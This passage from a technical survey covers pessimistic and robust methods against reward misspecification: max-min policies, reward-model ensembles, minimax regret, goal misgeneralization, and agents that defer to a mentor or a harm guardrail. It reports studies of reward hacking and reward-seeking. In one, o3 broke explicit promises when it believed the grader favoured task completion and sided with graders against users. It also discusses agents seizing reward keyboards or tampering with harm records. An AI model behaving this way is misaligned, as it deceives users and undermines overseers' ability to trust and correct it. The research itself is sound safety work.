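The figures leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visited, where the worst case has no limit. In the traffic simulator, ORPO spent about 0.04% of its time on these, and max-min spent none. In the tomato grid, ORPO with the longer-trained discriminator has the best score in the table but visits unseen states and actions three times as often as max-min. Max-min does better only if a reward for these could be lower than about −13,500 on the standardised scale. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator flagged no unseen states or actions for any policy, and Liu, Sun and Zheng suspect that it may have missed them.

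Every number in the table is negative. An agent that copied the reference policy would score exactly 0, so none of these policies maximises the max-min objective, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of them improves on the reference policy. In traffic, pandemic and glucose, training started from a copy of the reference policy and ended with a worse guarantee. The cause is probably the estimated ratio $\mu/\nu$, since a few large errors in it can swamp the penalty. Training and measurement both use this estimate, so the problem could be in either. Liu, Sun and Zheng prove that the error in the ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error may take sixteen times as much data. Their proof also assumes realizability, which here means that the discriminator's network can represent the true ratio.

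The improvements in true reward are still real. They are experimental results, though, and the guarantee does not explain them.

### When the assumed correlation is wrong

The designers have to tell the agent what $r$ is. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, in each environment, and they report the results for all but the language model. Max-min beat the reference policy on the true reward in only 13 of these 36 cases:

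| Environment | Value of $r$ used in the main results | Values that beat the reference policy | Lowest true return | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 0.3–0.4 | −1,428 | −1,004 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | 0.7–0.9 | −19.27 | −12.01 |
| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | 0.7–0.9 | −169.3 | −79.7 |
| Tomato | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.13 | 5.96 |

ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 cases when the experimenters converted the same values of $r$ into penalties. Those penalties covered a much narrower range, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

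The failures at high values of $r$ make sense, because training relies too heavily on the proxy. In traffic, a policy trained with $r = 0.9$ has a worst case of −95,100 if the correlation is actually 0.3, compared with −268 for a policy trained with $r = 0.3$. The failures at low values are harder to explain. Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute them to too much caution and recommend starting with a moderate $r$, but a very cautious agent should stay close to the reference policy and earn about the same true reward. With $r = 0.1$, the agent in the pandemic simulator earned −18.48, far less than the policy it started from. Relative to the proxy, the penalty is about 20 times as strong at $r = 0.1$ as at $r = 0.9$, so errors in estimating the penalty may have dominated the training.

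The experimenters say they chose $r$ for the main results by picking the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. This avoids using the true reward, but the comparison is uneven because a higher $r$ usually gives the adversary less freedom, which raises the same policy's worst-case return. The rule also doesn't explain the choice for the tomato grid, where 0.2 gave a worst case of −0.72 and the chosen value, 0.4, gave −1.37. The policy trained with 0.4 did visit the fewest unseen places, and it also had the highest true return.

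A separate test in traffic and pandemic scored the trained policies, kept fixed, on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each level of correlation. Max-min had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels, and the reference policy had the lowest average. So max-min may be a sensible choice against typical reward errors even where its worst-case guarantee is poor.

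### Known features with unknown weights

The adversary can choose very strange reward functions. If the designers know what the true reward depends on but not how much each feature matters, they can restrict the adversary to

$$R(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_n\phi_n(s,a), \qquad \theta_i \geq 0$$

where the $\phi_i$ are known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, and the $\theta_i$ are unknown weights. The weights must still give the assumed correlation with the proxy. The linear max-min method transforms the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable under the reference policy, finds the worst weights for the current policy, and then trains the policy against them.

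Linear max-min had the only positive worst cases in the experiments, 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic simulator, when the adversary was limited to rewards made from the proxy's own features. When the experimenters let the adversary use the true reward's features instead, the figures fell to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic simulator, the adversary put a large weight on political cost, which the proxy leaves out. Limiting the rewards to a chosen set of features is a form of realizability for rewards, because the guarantee holds only if the designers have listed every feature that matters.

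The method also applies only to rewards that break down into several useful features. The glucose and language model proxies each have a single feature, which leaves no weights to vary, and the tomato grid's reward doesn't break down usefully. Choosing good features for glucose would take medical knowledge that the experimenters didn't have.

### Who supplies the correlation and the reference policy

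Designers could estimate $r$ by asking people to give the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour. If 100 labelled cases show a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using the lower end for a cautious agent. They also propose minimax regret over $r$, which they have not yet tried. For each value of $r$, the agent would compare its worst case with the best achievable worst case, and it would minimise the largest shortfall.

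A sample can badly mislead designers about the correlation if the true reward includes rare disasters. Suppose the true reward equals the standardised proxy, except that once in a million steps a disaster reduces the reward by 10,000. This adds 100 to the true reward's variance, which lowers the true correlation to about 0.1. Yet a sample of 100,000 labelled steps would contain no disasters about 90% of the time, and the estimated correlation would then be 1. Quantilizers have the same problem with $\varepsilon$. A correlation may be easier to judge than an average error when mistakes are ordinary, but it is no easier when they are catastrophic.

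The reference policies in these experiments imitate existing controllers: a standard model of human driving, a mixture of real and invented lockdown policies, and a conventional algorithm for insulin doses. Designers of an AI system for a new kind of task may have no such controller to imitate. To leave the agent room to improve, the experimenters made the reference policy in the tomato grid take random actions 10% of the time. That is harmless there, but occasional random insulin doses would endanger a patient. A reference policy that takes a wider range of actions may also lower the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, since designers usually choose a proxy to suit ordinary behaviour.

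Both methods take the proxy, the reference policy and $r$ as fixed before training, so the agent never learns more about the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest that people could inspect the weights the adversary chooses in the linear version and use them to decide which parts of the proxy to correct.

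## Sets of reward models learned from human judgments

Designers can define a set of plausible rewards by their correlation with the proxy, but they have to guess how strong that correlation is. They could instead build the set from the evidence behind the proxy. Whether people write a reward function by hand or fit one to human choices, many other reward functions fit the same evidence about equally well, and an agent can hedge over all of them. Hedging protects the agent only if the set contains the true reward function, or at least one that scores the harmful actions as low as the true one does.

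### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to handwritten rewards. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward function on maps with only those kinds of terrain. The robot later meets lava, which she never considered, and drives through it.

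Inverse reward design treats the written reward $\tilde R$ as evidence about what Alice wanted in the environment she had in mind, $\mu_0$. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde R \mid R) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi_{\tilde R}, \mu_0, R)\big)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\pi_{\tilde R}$ is the robot's policy when it receives $\tilde R$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability distribution over $R$. Since $\mu_0$ contains no lava, a true reward that heavily penalises lava explains Alice's choice just as well as one that ignores it. So the robot learns a lot about the reward for grass but nothing about the reward for lava.

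The robot then draws a sample of reward functions from this distribution and takes the route with the best worst case. It avoids lava because some of the sampled functions penalise it. In simulated maps with 5% lava, this worked much better than taking the written reward literally, even when the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The task was harder under both approaches when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

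A maximin rule's choice depends on where each reward function has its zero, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. They got the best results by assigning zero reward to the average behaviour in the training environment. The robot then falls back on what it would have done in training, which was usually possible on the test maps.

They also compared taking the worst case over a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The second method is more cautious, because an imagined adversary can choose a different reward function at each step. It was also more reliable, since a small sample of reward functions rarely includes one that penalises every dangerous kind of terrain.

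This robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and it needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward. If the robot could describe terrain only by amounts of red, green and blue, for example, probably no weighted sum of the three would express what Alice wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer further questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a later method that corrects a written reward using people's preferences. The method assumes that any errors in the written reward are overestimates. When the experimenters broke this assumption in a grid world, the method still reached near-optimal performance but needed more feedback.

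### Reward models that disagree

If developers of a language model fit a reward model to the same human choices several times, starting from different random numbers, the resulting models score familiar answers similarly but may disagree about unusual ones. Such a group is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score three answers as follows:

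| Answer | Scores | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| B | 0.5 from all five | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If only A and B are available, the mean picks A and the two cautious rules pick B. But if C is a bad answer that all five models overrate, every rule picks C.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. If a language model's training includes a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, and the designers are pessimistic about an uncertain score $r$, the effective reward is

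$$-\tau \ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

This value approaches the mean when the penalty is very strong and the lowest score when it is very weak. In between, it is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2\tau$. For answer A and $\tau = 1$, the exact value is −1.42 and the approximation gives −1. So an agent should be more pessimistic about its reward models when it is less tightly constrained to stay close to its reference policy.

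Taking the lowest score for each answer differs slightly from the maximin rule of an infrafunction, which averages each reward function over the agent's whole policy and then takes the lowest average. The lowest scores form a single ordinary reward function, so training on them gives an agent no reason to randomise. For example, the bird that couldn't tell which of two levers gave good seeds would score both levers at 0 and see no benefit in dividing its time between them.

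Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges to label pairs of answers, then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels, since people often disagree about which answer is better. They then chose the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt. Ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the two cautious rules prevented overoptimisation, in which the true reward falls as the proxy keeps rising, but the mean did not.

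They also trained a language model on the ensembles with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. With a single reward model, this took a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably lowered performance.

These results are good, but the setup favours ensembles. The large reward model served as the ground truth, so the experiment could not detect mistakes about human preferences that the large and small models shared. The setup also included random label noise, which separately trained models are likely to handle differently.

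### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for three tasks: summarising online posts, assisting users, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles. The first two tasks used real human choices. At each of three model sizes, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models per task. The 25 were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the first two tasks.

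To give the reward models a common zero point, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of answers towards zero.

In the summarising task, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of several summaries, which a larger reward model then compared with one from the original language model. The larger model scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it, 87.3% when an ensemble of five with the same pretraining did, and 90% when the five had different pretraining. Combining the scores pessimistically added little. The rules for combining them performed similarly, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives.

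Reinforcement learning then exposed errors that all the reward models shared. About 8% of the assistant's answers in the human data were lists, compared with roughly 50% after training on an ensemble. Summaries of posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors less likely. Training on an ensemble produced the same patterns as training on its individual members.

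Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between models, and adding models can reduce only that part.

Newer reward models still share errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five and found that all of them significantly favoured answers that agree with the user. The four newer models did much better than the oldest, but hedging over all five would probably leave some of this bias.

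The lowest-score rule can still work if, for each bad answer, at least one model rates it correctly. Training models on the same human choices with different random seeds does not ensure this, especially when people tend to prefer something bad, such as flattery.

### Searching for the worst reward that fits the data

Five reward models are a tiny sample of those that fit a set of human choices. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, search for a particularly unfavourable one. Let $\mu_r$ be the distribution of answers that results from picking the best of $n$ according to reward model $r$, and let $\nu$ be the reference policy's distribution. Their method looks for the $r$ that minimises

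$$\mu_r(r) - \nu(r) + c\,L(r)$$

where $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human choices and $c$ sets how much this matters. In each round, the program draws 64 answers from a language model and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. It then adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's advantage over a reference answer, without fitting the human choices much worse. An unusual answer keeps a high score only if the data support it.

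The experimenters trained language models with a billion parameters to summarise posts, and a larger model judged the results against human-written summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, training failed badly with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. But the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 percentage points above the ordinary model's, so pessimism mostly served as a substitute for the penalty here. Pessimism did better at continuing film reviews in a positive tone, scoring 98.3 against 95.0 for the best rival method.

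Xu and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the human choices cover well, and that the gap shrinks with the square root of the number of choices. The theorem again assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is among the reward models under consideration. The bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. It applies only to an agent that picks the best of $n$ answers, whereas the 40.8% comes from PPO with no limit on how far it can move. In the quantilizer example with 1,000 actions, an agent that adopted the worst-case reward function as its only goal could lose its protection, and the theorem does not rule this out for PPO.

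*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) detects unfamiliar answers more directly. It adapts Random Network Distillation, a technique that gives agents a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Instead of adding a bonus, it makes reward estimates more pessimistic for unfamiliar answers. This could catch some errors that the members of an ensemble share, since it doesn't rely on disagreement between them. The paper proves that the method improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ sampling, but only in a deliberately simplified setting.

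Some methods for robust training from human feedback do not hedge over rewards. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) fits a single reward model that performs well on the worst distribution of human choices within a certain distance of the training data. It then uses that reward model to train the language model for the worst nearby distribution of prompts. This helps if users ask different questions from those in the training data. But if the people who made the choices prefer flattery on every topic, reweighting the data will not remove that preference.

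### Minimax regret over rewards

Training for the worst case can be too cautious, so Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, minimise the largest regret instead. For each prompt, they consider every reward function whose differences from the proxy, added up over all possible answers, come to at most $\delta$. If answer $i$ has proxy score $f_i$ and the agent gives it with probability $\pi_i$, the two rules are:

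- maximin: maximise $\;\sum_i \pi_i f_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$
- minimax regret: minimise $\;\delta + \max_i (f_i - \delta \pi_i) - \sum_i \pi_i f_i$

The maximin policy is a quantilizer with a uniform reference distribution. Suppose three answers have proxy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0, and $\delta = 1$. Maximin picks each of the first two half the time. Minimax regret picks the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, which lowers the largest regret from 0.6 to 0.48. Minimax regret makes more use of the proxy's ranking, because maximin gives every answer it keeps the same probability.

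An adversary can always cause the largest regret by raising the reward of a single answer that the agent gives too rarely. The agent therefore guards against missed opportunities at least as much as against hidden harm, and the practical algorithm adds a bonus to answers with high proxy scores. The agent is less likely to rely on one overrated answer, but only because it spreads its choices over several answers.

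Wang and colleagues trained a language model with half a billion parameters and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. The table shows the highest gain in true reward that some of the methods reached during training:

| Method | Highest gain |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO (standard algorithm) | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
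| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Maximin | 0.79 |

Ensembles did worse than plain PPO here, whereas Coste and colleagues found that cautious ensembles always matched or beat a single reward model. One likely reason is that they compared results at the end of training, while a comparison of peaks ignores the later decline that ensembles mainly prevent. However, designers can't see the peak in true reward. The experimenters also used the larger reward model to tune the method's settings, including the initial size of $\delta$.

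Wang and colleagues prove that minimax regret earns at least as much true reward as maximin if the proxy ranks all answers correctly. But then the agent would do best to ignore the uncertainty and always give the answer the proxy ranks highest. They also prove regret bounds for wrongly ranked answers. These bounds again require the true reward to be in the set.

### Situations that tell two goals apart

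An agent can learn the wrong goal even if every reward it received in training was correct, a failure called goal misgeneralization. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese earn almost the same reward, so training may produce a mouse that runs skilfully to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

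*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that ordinary training allows goal misgeneralization. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. If only one maze in 1,000 has its cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 on average. Training with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001 or more can therefore produce this mouse, even though it may fail in almost every maze when the cheese is placed elsewhere.

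In minimax-regret training, an adversary would choose only mazes where the mouse's regret is high, which are the ones with the cheese elsewhere. A mouse that can see the whole maze could in principle have zero regret in every maze, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each one, however often each kind appears later. Maximin would be a poor substitute because its adversary could choose mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the mouse would learn nothing.

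In experiments with three kinds of grid world, ordinary training succeeded only once unusual mazes made up about 10% of the total in two of them and 1% in the third. The best minimax-regret method succeeded in all three as long as there were any such mazes, even one in 100,000. But this version calculated regret exactly by solving each maze, which isn't possible in most real tasks. When the method estimated regret from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests, because the agent rarely got a high score by luck and the method therefore underestimated what score was possible. An adversary also can't choose situations that it has no way to find or create.

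This approach hedges over environments but keeps the reward fixed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the rare situations that distinguish the two goals, though they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those situations. For example, if the adversary found a map with lava and scored the robot by Alice's reward function, the training would teach the robot to drive through the lava.

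### When the goal is the score itself

Even if the reward is reliable in every training situation, training can't rule out that the model's goal is to get a high score from the grader, the automated process that assigns rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that shares the developers' aims.

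To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour.

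They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training:

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests, versions from later in training also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers, though more strongly in some tests than in others. The method doesn't show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the results don't show how o3 would have behaved after safety training.

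The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to train in more varied situations, as the minimax-regret adversary does. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts the grader scores well in every situation, so it has no regret anywhere and satisfies the theorem about the mazes. No training situation can penalise it for pursuing the score, because training penalises a model only by lowering its score.

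A more accurate grader could still make reward-seeking less likely to develop. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the models believed about the grader shifted their behaviour toward what the grader favoured, by an average of 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. Pessimistic reward models that give cheating a low score might prevent some of this reward-seeking.

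But such reward models influence a network only through the scores they give it during training. Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent calculates a worst case every time it chooses a policy, so its caution is part of how it decides. A network trained on worst-case scores might learn to be cautious in the same way, or it might learn to do whatever gets high scores. In the second case, its caution could disappear as soon as it believed it was no longer being scored.

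## Pessimistic agents that ask a human

An agent that works out its worst case every time it acts can also notice when all its options look bad and let a person choose instead. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a theoretical design for such an agent. The agent plans for the worst of the explanations that its experience leaves plausible. When that worst case looks poor compared with what a trusted person, called the mentor, might achieve, the agent hands over control. The mentor could also be a computer program known to be safe.

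A mentor can help an agent avoid traps. In Hutter's example, the first move determines whether the agent gets full reward forever or none. The agent loses nothing if a mentor who knows the right move makes it.

### The worst case among plausible models

Cohen and Hutter's agent has a list of world models, which may be infinitely long. Each model takes the history and the next action and gives probabilities for the next observation and the next reward. Bayes' rule gives every model a weight. At each step, the agent ranks the models by weight and takes them from the top until their weights add up to more than a fixed share $\beta$. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent then looks for the policy that solves

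$$\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from now on if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose five models have weights of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, and $\beta$ is 0.95. The first three add up to 0.93, so the agent includes the fourth and ignores the fifth. Within the set, the weights no longer matter, and the model with a weight of 0.04 can rule out a plan as easily as the one with 0.60. An infra-Bayesian agent, by contrast, applies maximin inside each hypothesis and then averages over hypotheses.

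Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent needs a rule for when to defer to the mentor. It keeps a second list of models, which describe how the mentor behaves. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random, according to their weights, and calculates the reward $X$ that this mentor could expect in this world. The agent defers if $X > Y + Z$, where $Y$ is its own worst case and $Z$ is a random positive number. For example, if $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, an agent with $X = 0.8$ and $Y = 0.5$ defers 15% of the time. It always defers if $Y = 0$, because then every option has the lowest possible worst case.

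The comparison favours the mentor because the mentor's result comes from a randomly drawn model, while the agent's own comes from the worst one. An agent that judged everything by the worst case might see no value in asking.

### Matching the mentor and respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's would from the same point, and the probability of deferring falls to zero. Models that keep mispredicting the results of the agent's behaviour lose weight, so all the top models eventually predict those results correctly, though their predictions can still differ for actions the agent has never tried.

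The theorems give no indication of how long any of this takes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) also object to guarantees that compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has fallen into a trap meets such a guarantee, because a mentor who started in the trap could do no better.

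A separate theorem deals with disasters. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened and that a program could recognise, such as the agent wiping its own records. If the list of models is rich enough, it includes a "doom model" that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no evidence can separate the two models, so the doom model keeps a fixed share of the true model's weight. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom model stays in the set, and any policy that would cause $E$ at once has a worst case of zero. The agent then does something else or defers. The probability that it ever causes $E$ before the mentor does is at most

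$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

where $w_E$ is the doom model's initial weight.

Designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it, but they may have to make the agent extremely pessimistic. If $w_E$ is one in a million and they want a risk below 1%, $1-\beta$ has to be below one in 100 million. The agent must then take a great many far-fetched models seriously. It will also avoid good events that have never happened, since the doom model for a good event is just as hard to refute.

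Cohen and Hutter show that even an extremely pessimistic agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In their example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever $\beta$ is. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% sure that they don't.

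The observer has never been sure before, so a very pessimistic agent should almost never be the first to make the observer sure. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the final choice that convinces the observer. The agent can thus set up a situation in which an innocent mentor takes the last step. Designers who rely on the theorem therefore have to trust the mentor in situations the agent has created, as well as in ordinary ones.

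### Which errors in the reward the hedge covers

The infra-Bayesian regret bounds apply to an agent that knows a formula for calculating its reward, so it is certain what reward an unfamiliar event will bring. Cohen and Hutter's agent uses world models that predict rewards along with observations, so it can know exactly what an action will do and still be unsure what reward will follow.

Cohen and Hutter give an informal example in which a person in Oxford types in the agent's rewards. One model says the reward is whatever number someone enters at the keyboard, and another says it is how satisfied the person is. Both models fit the data so far, and an ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. The pessimistic agent leaves the keyboard alone because the second model predicts a low reward for seizing it. Cohen and Hutter don't claim to have settled the matter,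 and they advise giving more weight to the worry about the ordinary agent than to the reassurance about the pessimistic one.

The hedge therefore covers differences between the proxy reward and the true reward that have not yet shown up in the data. These differences can come from tampering with the reward signal, or from a reward that works in familiar situations but fails in strange ones. The theorem about unprecedented events applies even if the proxy would score the event highly, since the agent can't know that until the event happens.

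Pessimism alone does not protect the agent from errors in the rewards it already receives. If the bird gets a reward of 1 for every mouldy seed, a model that predicts 0 for mouldy seeds contradicts the data and soon drops out of the set. The bird then has no reason to avoid Lever 1. If its keeper acts as mentor and never steps on Lever 1, a sufficiently pessimistic bird will probably never step on it either, so it will never collect the misleading rewards. But this protection depends on the keeper's example and ends once the keeper steps on the lever.

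### An advisor who stays out of traps

A year before Cohen and Hutter, Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for worlds with traps by letting the agent use outside help. The agent acts in a world with finitely many states and has $N$ hypotheses, each describing how the world responds and how a human advisor behaves. The advisor must be "sane", which means never entering a trap and, in every state, having at least a small probability $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run. In a bandit, where no action is a trap, even an advisor who picks levers at random is sane.

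The agent works in intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its probability and plans the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses that it hasn't discarded as too improbable. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take the planned action, the agent delegates the choice to the advisor and watches. Because the hypotheses disagree about what the advisor will do, watching gives the agent information about which of them is true. The amount it can learn this way is limited, which limits how often it needs to delegate.

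Kosoy proves that the agent's average regret shrinks like $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If the agent plans 10,000 times as far ahead, it delegates about ten times as often, and the bound on its average regret falls to a tenth. This regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can do much better than a mediocre advisor. Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that their agent will match its mentor. Kosoy's bound grows roughly like $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses.

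All of Kosoy's hypotheses share one known reward function, so this agent does not hedge over rewards. The reward function also determines which advisors count as sane. Suppose Lever 1 drops the most seeds and the reward counts them all. A keeper who never chooses Lever 1 because of the mould is then not sane, since a sane advisor would sometimes choose it. The theorem therefore no longer applies, even though the keeper is right about what matters.

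### Blocking actions that might do harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the caution in a guardrail separate from the agent. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action will do harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. Harm is an event defined separately from the reward, so the reward doesn't have to include it.

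The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from a set of plausible theories. To choose the set, it ranks theories by their probability given the data and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and $\alpha = 0.1$, it keeps the first three. If the true theory has prior probability $p$ and $\alpha < \delta p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory never leaves the set, so the guardrail never underestimates the harm. This holds even if the agent's behaviour keeps changing and the data change as a result.

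Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit with ten levers that explodes if a single reward is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.00005. But when $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With intermediate values of $\alpha$, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the harm estimates over all theories. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions carry a 93% risk in total.

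The definition of harm can be wrong in the same way as a reward. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records it. The two agree until the recording fails. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories. It can then block the first attempt to tamper with the records, provided that tampering is harmful under the first theory. If that attempt succeeds, the data begin to favour the wrong theory.

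### One broad prior, or no reward at all

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get similar caution from an agent that averages over all computable models, like an ordinary Bayesian, instead of taking a worst case over a set. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue if it sticks to familiar behaviour, while anything new might bring $-L$. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. They present this as an alternative to maximin over several priors, since a single broad enough prior already allows for unknown dangers.

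Their safety theorem has no probability of failure. If a program of $K$ bits can recognise an event, and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for some constant $C$, the agent never causes the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, so an event that takes 30 bits to recognise needs an $L$ of about a billion times $2^C$. The agent also won't be the first to achieve something good, such as performance beyond its mentors' reach. And it might build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who later took over might be unable to stop that successor.

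Plaut and colleagues' agent learns without a reward signal, only from seeing what the mentor does. It takes an action if the mentor demonstrated that action in a closely similar situation, and otherwise it asks the mentor. They prove that both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$, even if some mistakes are irreversible. Regret here is how much less the agent earns than the mentor would have from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided has high regret.

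The theorem holds for any reward function that scores states and actions between 0 and 1. If the true reward has this form, the theorem applies to it without anyone having to write it down. This addresses reward misspecification more directly than hedging over world models does, but it gives the agent no way to aim to outperform its mentor.

### How much help, and from whom

An agent that asks for help less and less often can still ask many questions. Plaut and colleagues' bound on the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if $n = 1$ and about 530,000 if $n = 10$.

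Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands over for two reasons. The expected number of handovers for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

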